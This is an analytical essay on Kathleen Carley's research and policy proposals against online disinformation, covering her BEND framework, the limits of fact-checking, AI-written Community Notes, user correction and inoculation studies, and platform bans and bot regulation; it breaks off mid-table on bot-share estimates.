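# Kathleen Carley on policy responses to online disinformation

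## Why Carley thinks fact-checking is not enough

Kathleen M. Carley is a computational social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is inaccurate material that people pass on without that intent. Since at least 2019, Carley has spoken and written publicly about how platforms, governments and ordinary users should respond to disinformation. The most familiar remedy is fact-checking, which means testing whether a claim is true and publishing the result. Carley values fact-checking, but she thinks it misses much of what happens in an influence campaign, a coordinated effort to change what a group talks about, who talks to whom, or both.

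Carley joined Carnegie Mellon in 1984, and her research combines cognitive science, sociology and computer science, according to a University of Illinois biography. She directs the university's Center for Informed Democracy and Social Cybersecurity (IDeaS), which began in 2019 with a six-year, $5 million award from the Knight Foundation, the local news site NEXTpittsburgh reported. Defence agencies have paid for her work for much longer. In *Basic Lessons in ORA and AutoMap 2011*, a manual for her group's software, Carley and Columbus (2011) acknowledged money from the US Navy, Air Force and Army research offices and the Defense Department. She is also chief executive of Carley Technologies, the parent company of Netanomics.

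When Carley urges people to look past single claims to networks and tactics, she is recommending the kind of analysis her company, Netanomics, sells. Netanomics is licensed to supply and adapt ORA, a program for mapping who interacts with whom. The company says ORA came out of her research centre at Carnegie Mellon. In 2017 Carley signed *ORA*, a reference article on the program, as both professor and chief executive. Netanomics' *About us* page also lists software that turns text into networks, synthetic social media for training exercises, and consulting on "influence and narrative assessment", with defence and public health bodies among the customers. Her commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to want support from outside her group.

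### Social cybersecurity and BEND

Carley calls her field social cybersecurity. Ordinary cybersecurity protects machines, while hers is the study of how people manipulate individuals and groups through digital media and how to protect them. In *Social cybersecurity*, a sole-authored paper published in November 2020, she set out BEND, a framework of 16 moves that occur in influence campaigns. Eight act on the message and eight on the social network. The target is usually a topic-oriented community, which is a set of accounts that interact about the same subject.

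Some of the moves act on the message. For example, to *dismay* is to send messages that make people sad or angry, and to *distract* is to bring up an irrelevant subject. Others act on the network, such as *build*, which means creating a group or the appearance of one, and *neutralize*, which means making an opinion leader matter less. ORA's professional version includes measures for all 16 moves, and Carley wrote that analysts had used them in NATO and naval exercises. In March 2025 her centre trained participants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States in the method, according to the IDeaS Center's *IDeaS in the News*.

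An example from Ukraine shows why networks matter to Carley. Young men who didn't know one another were posting provocative pictures of women. Bots (accounts run at least partly by software) began mentioning several of the men together in tweets. The men noticed each other, followed each other and became a community. Then the bots started tweeting about where to find guns and how to join the fighting. Carley was still telling this story in October 2025, when Varine (2025) reported in *CMU expert on AI* that she said the men eventually took up arms. A tweet that only mentions two strangers together makes no claim for a fact-checker to test.

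### The "reopen America" protests

Carley's fullest account of a campaign concerns the American protests against pandemic restrictions in the spring of 2020. It appears in *Social influence campaign in the cyber information environment*, her December 2020 essay for the Knight Foundation. She argued that disinformation played a critical role in the protests but needed an orchestrated campaign around it to be effective. She listed the campaign's steps without discussing what a fact-checker could have done at each one, though the answers are easy to infer.

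1. *Choose a divisive issue.* The issue was whether to reopen the country. That is a dispute over policy, and a fact-check cannot settle it.
2. *Place bots and trolls on both sides.* Trolls are people who set out to disrupt, often behind a fake persona. A fact-check examines statements, so it would have passed over the accounts.
3. *Make both groups look bigger.* Carley reported a spike of new accounts in late April. The deception lay in the apparent size of the crowd, which no post needed to assert.
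4. *Link the supporters to each other.* Bots sent messages connecting people who wanted to reopen. This is a build move, and again there was nothing to check.
5. *Attack the opposing leaders.* The targets were Democratic leaders in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. A fact-check would have caught a false accusation but not an insult.
6. *Frighten potential protesters.* Here the messages included disinformation about empty hospitals and government actions. A fact-checker could have done real work at this step, because anyone with access can find out whether a hospital is empty.
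7. *Keep one side on message and distract the other.* Supporters of reopening came to share hashtags while their opponents waded through irrelevant arguments. An irrelevant argument can be perfectly true.

So one of the seven steps clearly gave a fact-checker something to check, and one other may have. By Carley's account, the supporters became more connected and better coordinated, while the other side grew larger but more disorganised.

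The essay is short and doesn't compare the case with protests that grew without bots, so readers can't separate the campaign's effect from ordinary anger at lockdowns. Several steps in the example also depend on bot-detection software whose reliability is disputed. Carley wrote that she could tell someone was orchestrating the online debate but not who. The frightening stories, the only step a fact-check could address, may have mattered more than their place in the list suggests, because they gave people a reason to turn out.

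### Innuendo, speed and intent

Carley's main argument is that many campaigns contain no false statements. They work by innuendo, bad logic, or data without its context. In the Knight essay, she gave the example of tweets about voter fraud and vaccination, many of which "implied false facts but did not state them".

Her November 2020 paper makes this point more carefully in a table that divides disinformation into eight types, with an example of each and a judgement of what AI could do to detect it.

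| Type | Carley's example | What she thought AI could do in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news (a story in the form of a news report) | A naval destroyer crash in Hurricane Harvey | Identify the sites and check the facts |
| Fabrication with a picture | A Parkland student ripping up the Constitution | Identify fake images |
| Fabrication without a picture | An "opposition peso scam" in the Philippines | Perhaps help to find every copy of the story |
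| Propaganda | President Duterte's helicopter scaring off the Chinese | Help to classify the BEND moves |
| Conspiracy theory | Pizzagate, a rumour of child trafficking at a Washington pizzeria | Check the facts |
| Misquotation | The claim that the actor Brie Larson is racist and sexist | Check the facts and the stance |
| Missing context | The claim that voting makes you lose your hunting licence | Perhaps provide support tools |
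| Innuendo and bad logic | The anti-vaccination campaign | Give some support, but not solve it |

Carley's table presents fact-checking more favorably than her prose does. She names it as useful in three of the eight rows, and most of her examples contain a testable claim. She says outright that AI won't solve the problem only in the row on innuendo and bad logic. She also doesn't count how common each type of disinformation is, which one would need to know to estimate how much fact-checkers miss.

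The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) goes further, stating that "most disinformation campaigns rely less on blatant falsehood than on other strategies", but the committee's source was a paper from Carley's group. Independent researchers have since argued for a similar position, though without counts to support it. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) proposes the broader term "misrepresentation", which also covers fake actors and the strategic amplification of legitimate content. According to *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), European policy analysts now look less at whether an isolated message is true than at coordination, concealment and intent.

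Carley's complaint about speed reflects the tools of its time more closely. In November 2020 she wrote that fact-checking tools, with or without AI, were "providing valuable guidance" but took a long time to establish whether a story was inaccurate. She added that AI helped less the more unusual the storyline was and the faster it spread. Detectors at the time learned from hand-labelled examples, commonly 2,000 to 10,000 according to the National Academies, and the stories in circulation had often changed before the labelling was done.

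Another limit of fact-checking is that it can establish that a post is false but not whether its sender lied or made a mistake. Carley conceded that many stories labeled disinformation are simply alternative interpretations of facts. This is a rather weak argument against fact-checking, because a correction helps the reader either way, but intent matters when someone must decide what to do about the sender. Carley proposes inferring intent from the BEND moves, though in December 2020 she said only that researchers were beginning to be able to do so.

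Inferences from behaviour can go badly wrong too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of Hamilton 68, a dashboard whose operators claimed in 2017 to have found over 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence operations. Twitter employees reviewed the accounts and found them "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots".

Carley still calls fact-checking valuable, and she has encouraged individuals to check what they read. *Signs of Disinformation* (Lepird, Hicks and Carley, 2023) contains checklists of questions to ask about a suspicious story.

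### What AI fact-checkers can do now

Carley has long warned against expecting too much of AI, telling NEXTpittsburgh in August 2019 that it "is not going to solve everything". But her detailed judgement of AI fact-checking is six years old, and parts of it are now out of date.

The speed of fact-checking has changed most. On X, Community Notes volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and a note appears to everyone once raters who normally disagree find it helpful. X began allowing AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the programme at SpaceXAI, reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that met this standard in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.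 Only one of its two underlying models was specially trained on past notes. The other works from a detailed prompt and live web searches, so Carley's point about outdated training sets is now much weaker.

Notes still take time to appear, though, and most of that time is now spent waiting for people to notice a post and rate the note. The typical post was already about three hours old when it entered even the largest feed that AI writers draw from, and a note then needs roughly ten ratings before it can appear.

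AI-written notes are good as well as fast. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average, by about ten percentage points among centrists. The advantage was clear on health and conspiracy theories, two subjects in Carley's table, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Missing context also looks easier to deal with. Mike Caulfield, a researcher on information literacy, had an AI agent check 82 real, fake and wrongly captioned photos from X overnight. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

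Chatbots that people consult directly have a more mixed record. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the test used 30 questions on six chatbots and four search engines. The same week, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content, even after Full Fact had published articles on the claims.

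An accurate fact-check may also fail to help its reader. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes the results of experiments with chatbot fact-checkers as mixed and cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's checks did not necessarily improve people's judgement of headlines.

Innuendo is still hard to fact-check, though researchers are working on it. Mark Finlayson of Florida International University is training AI to recognise a campaign's narrative patterns rather than its false claims, according to FIU News' *Training AI to detect disinformation* (2026). No fact-checker, human or artificial, can counter the network moves, and AI may make those easier to carry out. Researchers writing in *Science* in January 2026 warned of AI personas that manufacture "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees, according to UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy*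 (2026).

Carley's own later remarks concern detection and disguise more than fact-checking. In October 2025 she described a contest in which fakers get better tools, detectors catch up, and the fakers improve again. A year later, in *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (Williams, 2026), she discussed "pink slime" sites, partisan outlets that pose as local newspapers. She said they carry real local information, such as sports scores, and make national stories look local by adding a picture of someone from the area. A fact-check of the scores would find them correct but miss the deception, which is about who is publishing and why. Her colleagues examined 14,581 Facebook advertisements and found that spending on such sites rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions before the 2020 and 2024 elections. These figures don't show whether the sites changed readers'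 beliefs, and Carley spoke only of "a potential for a disproportionate effect" on them.

### How much does disinformation matter?

Critics doubt that online misinformation has a large effect. The Cato Institute argues that observers overstate both its amount and its power. By some estimates, fake news makes up about 0.15% of the average American's media diet, and most of it is seen by a small group of users who tend to believe it already or lean that way. People also share false stories to mock them or to cheer for their side, so sharing a story is poor evidence of believing it. Surveys also exaggerate belief in false stories. Over 90% of the 180 surveys reviewed in one study gave respondents no clear way to say they didn't know.

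Carley's own findings on the quantity of disinformation are consistent with this. In December 2020 she wrote that "most messages shared on Twitter were not disinformation", and that most were not even about the subjects that disinformation concerned. Earlier that year, in the abstract of her talk *Social Cybersecurity*, she had put the flow of COVID-19 disinformation at more than 20 times that of most disasters. Both statements can be true, since twenty times a very small share can still be a small share.

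Carley has at least the beginning of a reply about effects. She argued in November 2020 that large data sets reveal average behaviour, whereas most social change happens "on the fringe, and in the margins". If that is right, the average media diet is the wrong thing to measure. By her account, the reopen campaign targeted people who already agreed and tried to get them to act together, so a small, predisposed audience is not reassuring. I think this is a good answer on prevalence, but she still has to show that linking those people changed what they did. In the same paper she listed the effectiveness of campaigns among the field's open problems and complained that researchers mostly measured reach, such as followers and likes.

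A newer study comes closer to measuring effect. In an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe tracking 11 stories that a Russian campaign had invented about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story included a word, such as "Cartier", that people had rarely used alongside his name, so the researchers could count posts on X containing both. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy. Linvill thinks the campaign aimed to change what people talked about rather than what they believed.

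This evidence comes from outside Carley's group and supports her claim that campaigns try to steer conversation. It supports her case against fact-checking less well, because every one of these stories rested on a concrete lie that a fact-checker could refute. But a post that debunks the Cartier story also contains the word "Cartier", so a correction can add to the conversation the campaign wanted. The 8% figure does not measure whether the talk changed anyone's vote or any government's policy.

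Cato's other objection, which is about definitions, is a stronger challenge to Carley. If "misleading" material counts as misinformation, so does nearly every opinion piece, because every writer selects facts and leaves out context. A neutral referee would therefore struggle to condemn the same campaigns that a fact-check cannot fault. Carley has acknowledged the difficulty. She wrote that it was "not clear whether there should be policies to stop it" when discussing the tweets that hinted at voter fraud without alleging it, and her 2020 abstract warned that wrongly flagging a story or a user has consequences for free speech, government control and privacy.

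## What she asks of users and trusted communities

Each reader decides what to believe and what to share, so advice to individuals doesn't require a neutral body to judge what is true. Much of Carley's advice to individuals dates from 2020, during the pandemic. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Q&A with Kathleen Carley on the spread of coronavirus disinformation* (2020), she urged people that March to call out disinformation because some of it was deadly. She also told them not to share jokes or satire about the virus, since readers might take them seriously.

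Carley and M. Anthony Mills of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, wrote in a 2020 op-ed for The Fulcrum, *Our duty as citizens includes combatting pandemic's digital disinformation*, that resilience "will depend on an active citizenry". They told readers to doubt cures that sound too good and reports of government action that sound draconian or implausible. They also asked people to be careful about what they share, including memes that look harmless, and thought experts and policymakers needed these habits as much as anyone. The tip about draconian measures was a poor guide that year, because governments were ordering people to stay at home.

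In *Experts Discuss Combating Disinformation One Month from the Election*, Mattera (2020) reported on an October 2020 panel where Carley recommended calling out disinformation online, checking facts, and building a trusted network of people with whom to share reliable information. Another panellist, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called digital literacy "the most important thing in this space", by which he meant teaching people how to consume and question information online. Mattera does not report Carley ranking it this way.

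### Who is repeating the story?

Much of this is ordinary media literacy, but Carley adds a point about repetition from her work on networks. A story seems better supported when it turns up in five places than when it turns up in one. Carley and Mills warned that campaigns use bots so that people see the same disinformation in many venues, and they cited her centre's estimate that about two-thirds of the users spreading fake stories on Twitter were bots. Carley had already listed two related tricks in her June 2019 slides, *Social Cyber-Security Dynamics*: creating the appearance of consensus and of "multi-point confirmation".

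A reader should ask who is amplifying a story and whether the different places they saw it all got it from one source, because five posts that link to the same video are one piece of evidence. Carley doesn't put these questions to readers in the op-ed or the slides, but they follow from what she says there.

A user can often trace a story back by following its links. Working out who is amplifying it is much harder, because a feed shows only some of the accounts involved. Even bot detectors disagree, as Carley noted in the 2019 slides, so a user has little chance of telling bots from enthusiastic people.

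### Direct lies and missions

In the same slides, Carley distinguished direct lies from disinformation that serves a group's mission. According to one slide, calling out and satire both work on direct lies, but calling out doesn't work on mission-driven disinformation, which also takes much longer to die away. She added that disinformation to or from groups with a "cultural ethos" and a mission is harder to disrupt.

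The slide has no figures, definitions or examples. The story that drinking bleach cures the coronavirus looks like a direct lie, while a movement's long opposition to vaccines looks more like a mission. The two can overlap, since a movement can adopt a direct lie and keep spreading it. The distinction between direct lies and missions is plausible, but on this evidence it summarizes Carley's experience rather than a measured result. It also implies that the simplest thing she asks of users should work best on the stories that would fade soonest anyway.

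Her proposal for trusted communities may suit the longer-lived kind better, although she didn't present it as an answer to that problem. In a Yahoo Finance interview that the IDeaS Center dates to January 2021, she said that some disinformation spread so widely because communities around its source were willing to repeat it "and act like megaphones". She argued that credible sources needed such communities too (quoted in Carnegie Mellon University, *Carley featured on Yahoo on disinformation*, 2021). In BEND's terms, this means using the network moves to support accurate information.

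Carley's call for trusted communities that gather around credible sources is in tension with her own account of echo chambers. In the 2019 slides, she described an echo chamber as a group whose members are closely connected both to each other and in what they talk about. The results she listed include a lack of objectivity, and suspicion or hostility towards newcomers with different narratives. A community that faithfully repeats a health agency's messages could develop the same problems, and it would also repeat the agency's mistakes. In the remarks quoted, she didn't say how trusted communities would stay open to correction.

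### What people do when they see misinformation

Calling out misinformation also depends on people being willing to do it. King, Phillips and Carley (2025), in *A path forward on online misinformation mitigation based on current user behavior*, surveyed 1,010 American adults who used social media at least once a week. The journal accepted the study's plan in March 2024, before the data were collected that July and August, which left the researchers less room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. About 93% of respondents said they had seen misinformation on social media, and 26% said they had posted some by accident.

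The researchers scored each response by effort. Ignoring a post scored 0. Reporting the post, or reporting, blocking or unfollowing the user who shared it, scored 1. A private message, a public correction or a separate post with the right information scored 2. Each respondent received one score for the most effortful response they had made and another for the most effortful response they thought people should make.

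| Who posted the misinformation | Respondents compared | Average gap between "should do" and "did" (0–2 scale) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close contact | 148 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A somewhat close contact | 370 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Someone not close | 880 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| The respondent | 256 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The effect size is the average gap divided by its standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium. Ignoring the post was the most common response at every level of closeness. The scoring may overstate how much people do, because someone who corrected one post and ignored a hundred still scored 2. King and colleagues call the gap hypocrisy, which seems harsh when the post is a stranger's, since ignoring it may be a sensible use of time.

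Closeness had a smaller effect than the gap. Respondents reported more effort with close contacts than with somewhat close ones (effect size 0.26), but there was no clear difference between somewhat close contacts and strangers. When the researchers added up all of a person's actions instead of counting only the most effortful one, the effect for close contacts fell to 0.11, and its range of plausible values included zero.

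People seem most willing to correct close contacts, and may be most persuasive with them, but fewer people seem to come across misinformation from close contacts. Only 148 respondents could be compared on it, against 880 for misinformation from people they weren't close to. The paper cites earlier research in which debunking worked better when it came from a friend or relative, which fits Carley's advice to build a trusted network.

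King and colleagues conclude that, because most people already approve of corrections, campaigns should help them act rather than try to win their approval. They suggest asking people to make a public pledge and then reminding them privately when they fall short. Platforms should explain their reporting tools and tell users what came of their reports. They could also nudge people to update their own false posts instead of deleting them. Deletion was the most common reaction to one's own mistake, but although it stops a post from spreading, people who have already read the post don't learn that it was false.

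In *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation*, King adds that platforms could prompt users when a close contact shares misinformation. The proposal still relies on fact-checking, because a platform would first have to identify the post as misinformation.

Survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as misinformation. This limit matters more for Carley's advice than the usual worries about memory and wanting to look good. At least 70% of every party group favoured a high-effort response when a close contact posts misinformation. But strong Republicans and strong Democrats may have had opposite posts in mind, so more corrections would not necessarily mean more accurate corrections.

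### Does training help?

If people approve of correcting others but seldom do it, training might close the gap. King and Carley tested this in *Empowering Individuals to Combat Misinformation Through Media Literacy Training*, with 23 government analysts on a two-week course in Florida in February 2024. A 30-minute session covered why people hold back from correcting others, common logical fallacies, and effective ways to debunk false claims. The analysts said how they would respond to four false posts before the session and four different ones after it.

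The number who chose at least one high-effort response rose from one to six. Almost all of the change came from people who would already have reported or blocked someone, and the number who would do nothing rose from seven to eight. King (2025), in *Effective and Practical Strategies for Combatting Misinformation*, a doctoral thesis that Carley supervised, gives slightly different counts for the same study. In the thesis, the high-effort group grew from zero to five, and eight people would do nothing both before and after. Seven analysts raised their effort and three lowered it, but the change was not statistically significant in a test comparing each person's two answers (p = 0.16).

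King and Carley call the results promising, which is generous for a study with 23 participants and no control group. Participants said they would intervene just after hearing why they should, and nobody checked whether they later did. The centre was still promoting the idea in January 2026, when King (2026) presented a published version of the study in *Teaching People to Counter Misinformation, Not Just Spot It*.

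The analysts' explanations fit the distinction on Carley's slide. Thirteen of the 23 said some content was too far gone to be worth answering. One wrote, "I just don't think i could change the mind" of a flat-earther. Others were more willing to respond when a claim was plainly false and easy to debunk.

King's thesis also reports on a 45-minute session, held the same day, about spotting misinformation. The analysts were already good at this, and their score rose only from 87% to 88%. Their recognition of real news rose from 61% to 83%, a statistically significant improvement, and their confidence held steady. This is encouraging because such training can make people distrust everything. However, all the analysts saw one set of posts before the training and another after it, so scores could also have risen if the second set was easier. The team tried to prevent this by matching the sets on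 reviewers' ratings of difficulty.

The session taught people to follow an article's links back to their source, a habit directly relevant to faked confirmation. It also taught them to search for similar stories elsewhere, which is usually good practice but can mislead readers when a campaign has planted the same story in many places.

A larger test of training gives less reason for optimism. Wang, Phillips, Carley and two colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, studied inoculation, which means teaching people about a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, had found that short videos made people better at recognising such techniques, both in controlled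 experiments and on YouTube. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use the lesson when nobody asked them to.

In four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a mock social media feed and could like or share the posts. Partway through, some watched a video of about 90 seconds on emotional manipulation, while the others watched one about bananas, freezer burn or curling.

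In two of the experiments the feed contained real tweets, and the video lesson had no detectable effect on likes or shares. In another, researchers had written the posts to show several kinds of manipulation, and again the video did not reduce sharing. It reduced sharing only when the emotional posts were the only manipulative ones in the feed. Even then the effect was small, with an effect size of 0.16, and likes didn't change.

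These experiments measured engagement with emotional posts, not belief in false ones. An emotional tweet can be true, so it's no great failure if people keep sharing real ones. The mixed-feed result is more damaging, because people still shared posts that were designed to manipulate. Real feeds are even more varied, and few people browse them right after a lesson.

Other research has found similar results for sharing, but not for belief. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible, with an effect size of 0.36, but did not reliably reduce people's intention to share it. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) reports what Twitter users posted in September 2021 after some of them were exposed to an inoculation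 video. About 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites, both among users exposed to the video and in the comparison group.

Carley and Mills were asking for this unprompted use of a skill when they told readers to judge stories critically. The evidence suggests that a reminder at the right moment may work better than a lesson beforehand. In *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, a 2026 randomised trial, 41% of participants who had received standard prompts said they had flagged cancer misinformation elsewhere in the past week, against 24% of those who had received none. Prompts with a social cue made no reliable difference, which is a reason for caution about King and colleagues' idea of promoting corrections by stressing how popular they are. Neither kind of prompt led more people to post corrections, and organised groups can abuse the flagging that the standard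 prompts encouraged.

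## Removing posts, banning accounts and regulating bots

Platforms can also delete false posts or ban the accounts that send them. Carley has had doubts about bans since at least 2020. At the October 2020 panel that Mattera covered, she said social media was so full of disinformation that banning a message or a bot was less effective than it used to be. "If you ban it on Twitter, it will show up on Facebook," she said, and something banned on Facebook would show up on YouTube.

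Two months later, in her Knight essay, Carley was more tentative about a real case, Twitter's action against QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. She wrote that hate speech and support for QAnon had kept rising on Twitter and seemed to be building towards serious violence. After Twitter intervened, posts that supported QAnon and contained hate speech fell. She asked whether this was "just a correlation" and noted that many of those involved appeared to have gone "underground". QAnon discussion also spiked again on 17 and 18 October.

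Posts can fall on Twitter while they rise elsewhere, so the two statements are compatible. But showing displacement would require counting posts on several platforms before and after a ban. Carley gave no such counts, and she wrote in the same essay that nobody knew how activity on different platforms fitted together. Her October claim was therefore stronger than her evidence supported. Displacement can also be partial, since a group that moves to a site with a tenth of the audience loses most of its reach.

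In her November 2020 paper, Carley wrote that marketing firms hired to spread disinformation can place one story on several platforms at once, in a different form on each. So a copy that someone notices on Facebook after a Twitter ban may have been there all along. In that case, the ban didn't displace the story, though it still failed to get rid of it.

Later research gives her some support. Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, and his colleagues mapped the links between groups on 23 platforms. According to Scientific American's *How AI Bots Could Sabotage 2024 Elections around the World* (2024), they found that hateful extremist groups are more likely to start and last on small platforms, which usually have fewer resources for moderation. Material can spread from there to large sites such as YouTube, and the researchers estimated that a billion people were potentially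 vulnerable to it. That estimate includes everyone who could see the material, whether or not they did, and the map doesn't show whether bans pushed the groups onto small platforms.

Carley's later description of X, formerly Twitter, complicates her argument. She told Reuters in November 2024 that "X is a conduit from one platform to another," in a story Cyprus Mail published as *Musk and X are epicenter of US election misinformation, experts say* (2024). She was explaining how posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, who then had nearly 203 million followers, could spread to Reddit and Telegram. If posts spread from X in this way, removing one from X early enough should also reduce the number of copies elsewhere.

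### Going after the source

By 2024 Carley was recommending that platforms concentrate instead on the people and sites behind disinformation, because, she told Scientific American, there are "fewer bad actors than bad content". She said much disinformation came from a few main websites that linked to each other and used AI to write their content, so detecting one site would catch a great deal at once. She and Johnson agreed that moderating small communities, such as a single Facebook page or Telegram channel, would work better than banning whole categories of content.

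A case from that year's US election fits this advice. A fake video appeared to show someone destroying Pennsylvania mail-in ballots marked for Donald Trump. Cyprus Mail reported that, according to the disinformation-detection company Cyabra, one X account with 117,000 followers had played a key role in spreading it. X said it had acted against many accounts that shared the video.

Acting on sources saves a platform from judging every post, but each mistake does more harm, because wrongly removing a page silences everyone on it, including those posting accurate material, instead of removing a single statement. The partisan sites that pose as local newspapers would be hard cases, since they also publish real sports scores. And if AI can fill a website with articles, the owner of a banned site can presumably start another one fairly cheaply.

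### Who gets to flag a post?

Platforms often rely on users to tell them what to review. In *Social Cybersecurity* (Beskow and Carley, 2019), Carley and David Beskow, a US Army officer who was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, considered laws that would require platforms to let people flag fake or malicious posts. They warned that bots could also reach the flagging function, either through the ordinary website or app or through an API, the channel that software uses to read from a platform or post to it. The bots that post fake news could then flag accurate posts as fake "at the speed of algorithms".

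They offered this as a prediction and gave no example. How much harm it would do depends on what happens after a flag. If enough flags automatically hide a post, a bot operator can hide almost anything, at least for a while. If flags only put the post in a queue for a human reviewer, the operator can waste the reviewer's time but can't decide the outcome. People can also abuse reporting without automation. Six years later, Ng and Carley described users who try to silence people they dislike by repeatedly reporting them as bots. This is a problem for the advice Carley gave with King and colleagues that platforms should make reporting easier to understand and more rewarding.

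More broadly, Beskow and Carley worried that the new laws they had seen around the world, which tried to centralise control of information, all involved some censorship and some loss of free speech. They thought people would assume that government censorship was partisan. Private platforms already censored content, they wrote, but did so to keep the greatest number of users happy, and taking sides tends to lose them customers. Carley's 2020 talk abstract also warned that stories and users could be flagged by mistake.

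Any rule for removing disinformation will lead to some mistakes. Brookings' *How to deal with AI-enabled disinformation* explains that a company that defines disinformation too broadly silences people who post accurate and important news, while one that defines it too narrowly lets campaigns through. The paper often advises being conservative about blocking when a campaign is meant to work over a long period. Carley's 2019 slides suggest that mission-driven disinformation lasts longest, so platforms may have the most time to think about how to handle these campaigns.

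Carley wants people to decide which posts to remove and which accounts to ban. She and Mills argued in their 2020 op-ed that AI on its own was likely to fail because disinformation is often hard to distinguish from other material. In her November 2020 paper she added that bot detectors give a probability without explaining it. A moderator who knows only that an account scored 0.8 can't explain the decision to an owner who appeals.

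In an experiment that Ng and Carley cite, security students who tried to identify bots did about as well as random guessing. People seem better suited to judging what a post means, or whether it is a joke, than to judging whether software runs the account.

### Which bots to restrict

Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms or breaks relationships between users. They deliberately leave out intent. Many earlier definitions treated bots as malicious, but Ng and Carley argue that the same software can do good or harm. One bot in their data posted public health information about the coronavirus. Other bots collect information about people's needs and locations after a disaster so that rescuers know where to go. Ng and Carley suggest using bots for routine announcements, emergency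 messages and educational material.

*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) had already warned that a ban on all bots would remove customer service bots and automated assistants that people like, so regulators would have to distinguish bots by function.

The main restriction Ng and Carley propose is a ban on toxic language by bots. In all seven events they studied, bots used more abusive terms and expletives than humans. They hope a rule aimed only at bots would make social media less offensive without policing what people say. They call for randomised controlled tests before anyone adopts the ban. Ng (2025), in a summary also titled *What is a Social Media Bot?*, presents the idea to platforms and policymakers without calling for tests first.

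The proposal is hard to reconcile with Carley's earlier findings. In December 2020 she wrote that humans, not bots, generally sent the messages containing hate speech. Both findings can be true if bots swear more per account but humans, who are far more numerous, still send most of the abuse. In that case, the rule would not affect most of the abuse. She also wrote that bots had helped to create "communities of hate" that spring by linking hateful users to each other, which a bot can do by mentioning them in a polite message.

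Any rule that applies only to bots requires someone to decide which accounts are bots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that badly drafted bot-labeling laws could threaten anonymity and lead platforms to take down lawful human speech. It prefers California's law, which legislators wrote narrowly to address specific problems. If a platform banned toxic bots and mistook a person for one, that person would not be allowed to swear, though other people would.

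Ng and Carley divide the remaining work into three tasks: detect, differentiate and disrupt. Detecting means finding automated accounts even as their operators change tactics. Differentiating means judging from a bot's posts and relationships whether it is useful or harmful. They would like a rubric for this but expect it to be hard to write, partly because bots change; some switched sides on vaccination during the pandemic.

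Disrupting means stopping harmful bots without disturbing human conversations. Ng and Carley reject a blanket ban on bots because it would also remove people by mistake. Their study classed roughly a fifth of about 200 million users as bots. If one in twenty of those labels were wrong, a ban would remove about two million people.

They also ask whether a platform should ban a whole network when one account in it deserves a ban. In a case from Carley's November 2020 paper, a set of bots mentioned one another until they formed a community, which made the platform more likely to recommend their posts. They then followed and retweeted an imam popular with Syrian expatriates and sympathisers of the Islamic State group, and later promoted a website collecting money for Syrian children. Carley noted that the imam may not have known about any of this. Banning the whole network would have removed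 him and his followers along with the bots, although banning the bots alone would have broken up the scheme.

Carley's 2019 slides describe an attack on Iona Craig, an Irish journalist reporting on Yemen. Random accounts followed her every day for months, some with disturbing profile pictures, and by June 2018 about 18,800 of her followers had names typical of bots. Removing those accounts would have silenced very little legitimate speech.

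### How many bots are there?

The 2025 study used about 5 billion tweets from 2018 to 2021. The tweets were about elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus, the reopen America protests, and the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. The researchers scored every user from 0 to 1 with BotHunter, a program Beskow and Carley had developed, and counted anyone above 0.7 as a bot. Bots made up about 20% of users on average across events, and the highest share was 43%, for the 2020 US elections.

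Carley's group has published or publicised quite different figures over the years.

| What the group counted | Share of bots | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Users spreading fake stories on Twitter, 2020 | About two-thirds | Carley and Mills |
| Accounts tweeting about the coronavirus, 2020 | Nearly half | NPR headline listed by the IDeaS Center |
| Accounts pushing to reopen America, 2020 | Nearly half | MIT Technology Review headline listed by the IDeaS Center |
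| Users debating postal voting, October 2020 | About one-third | Carley |
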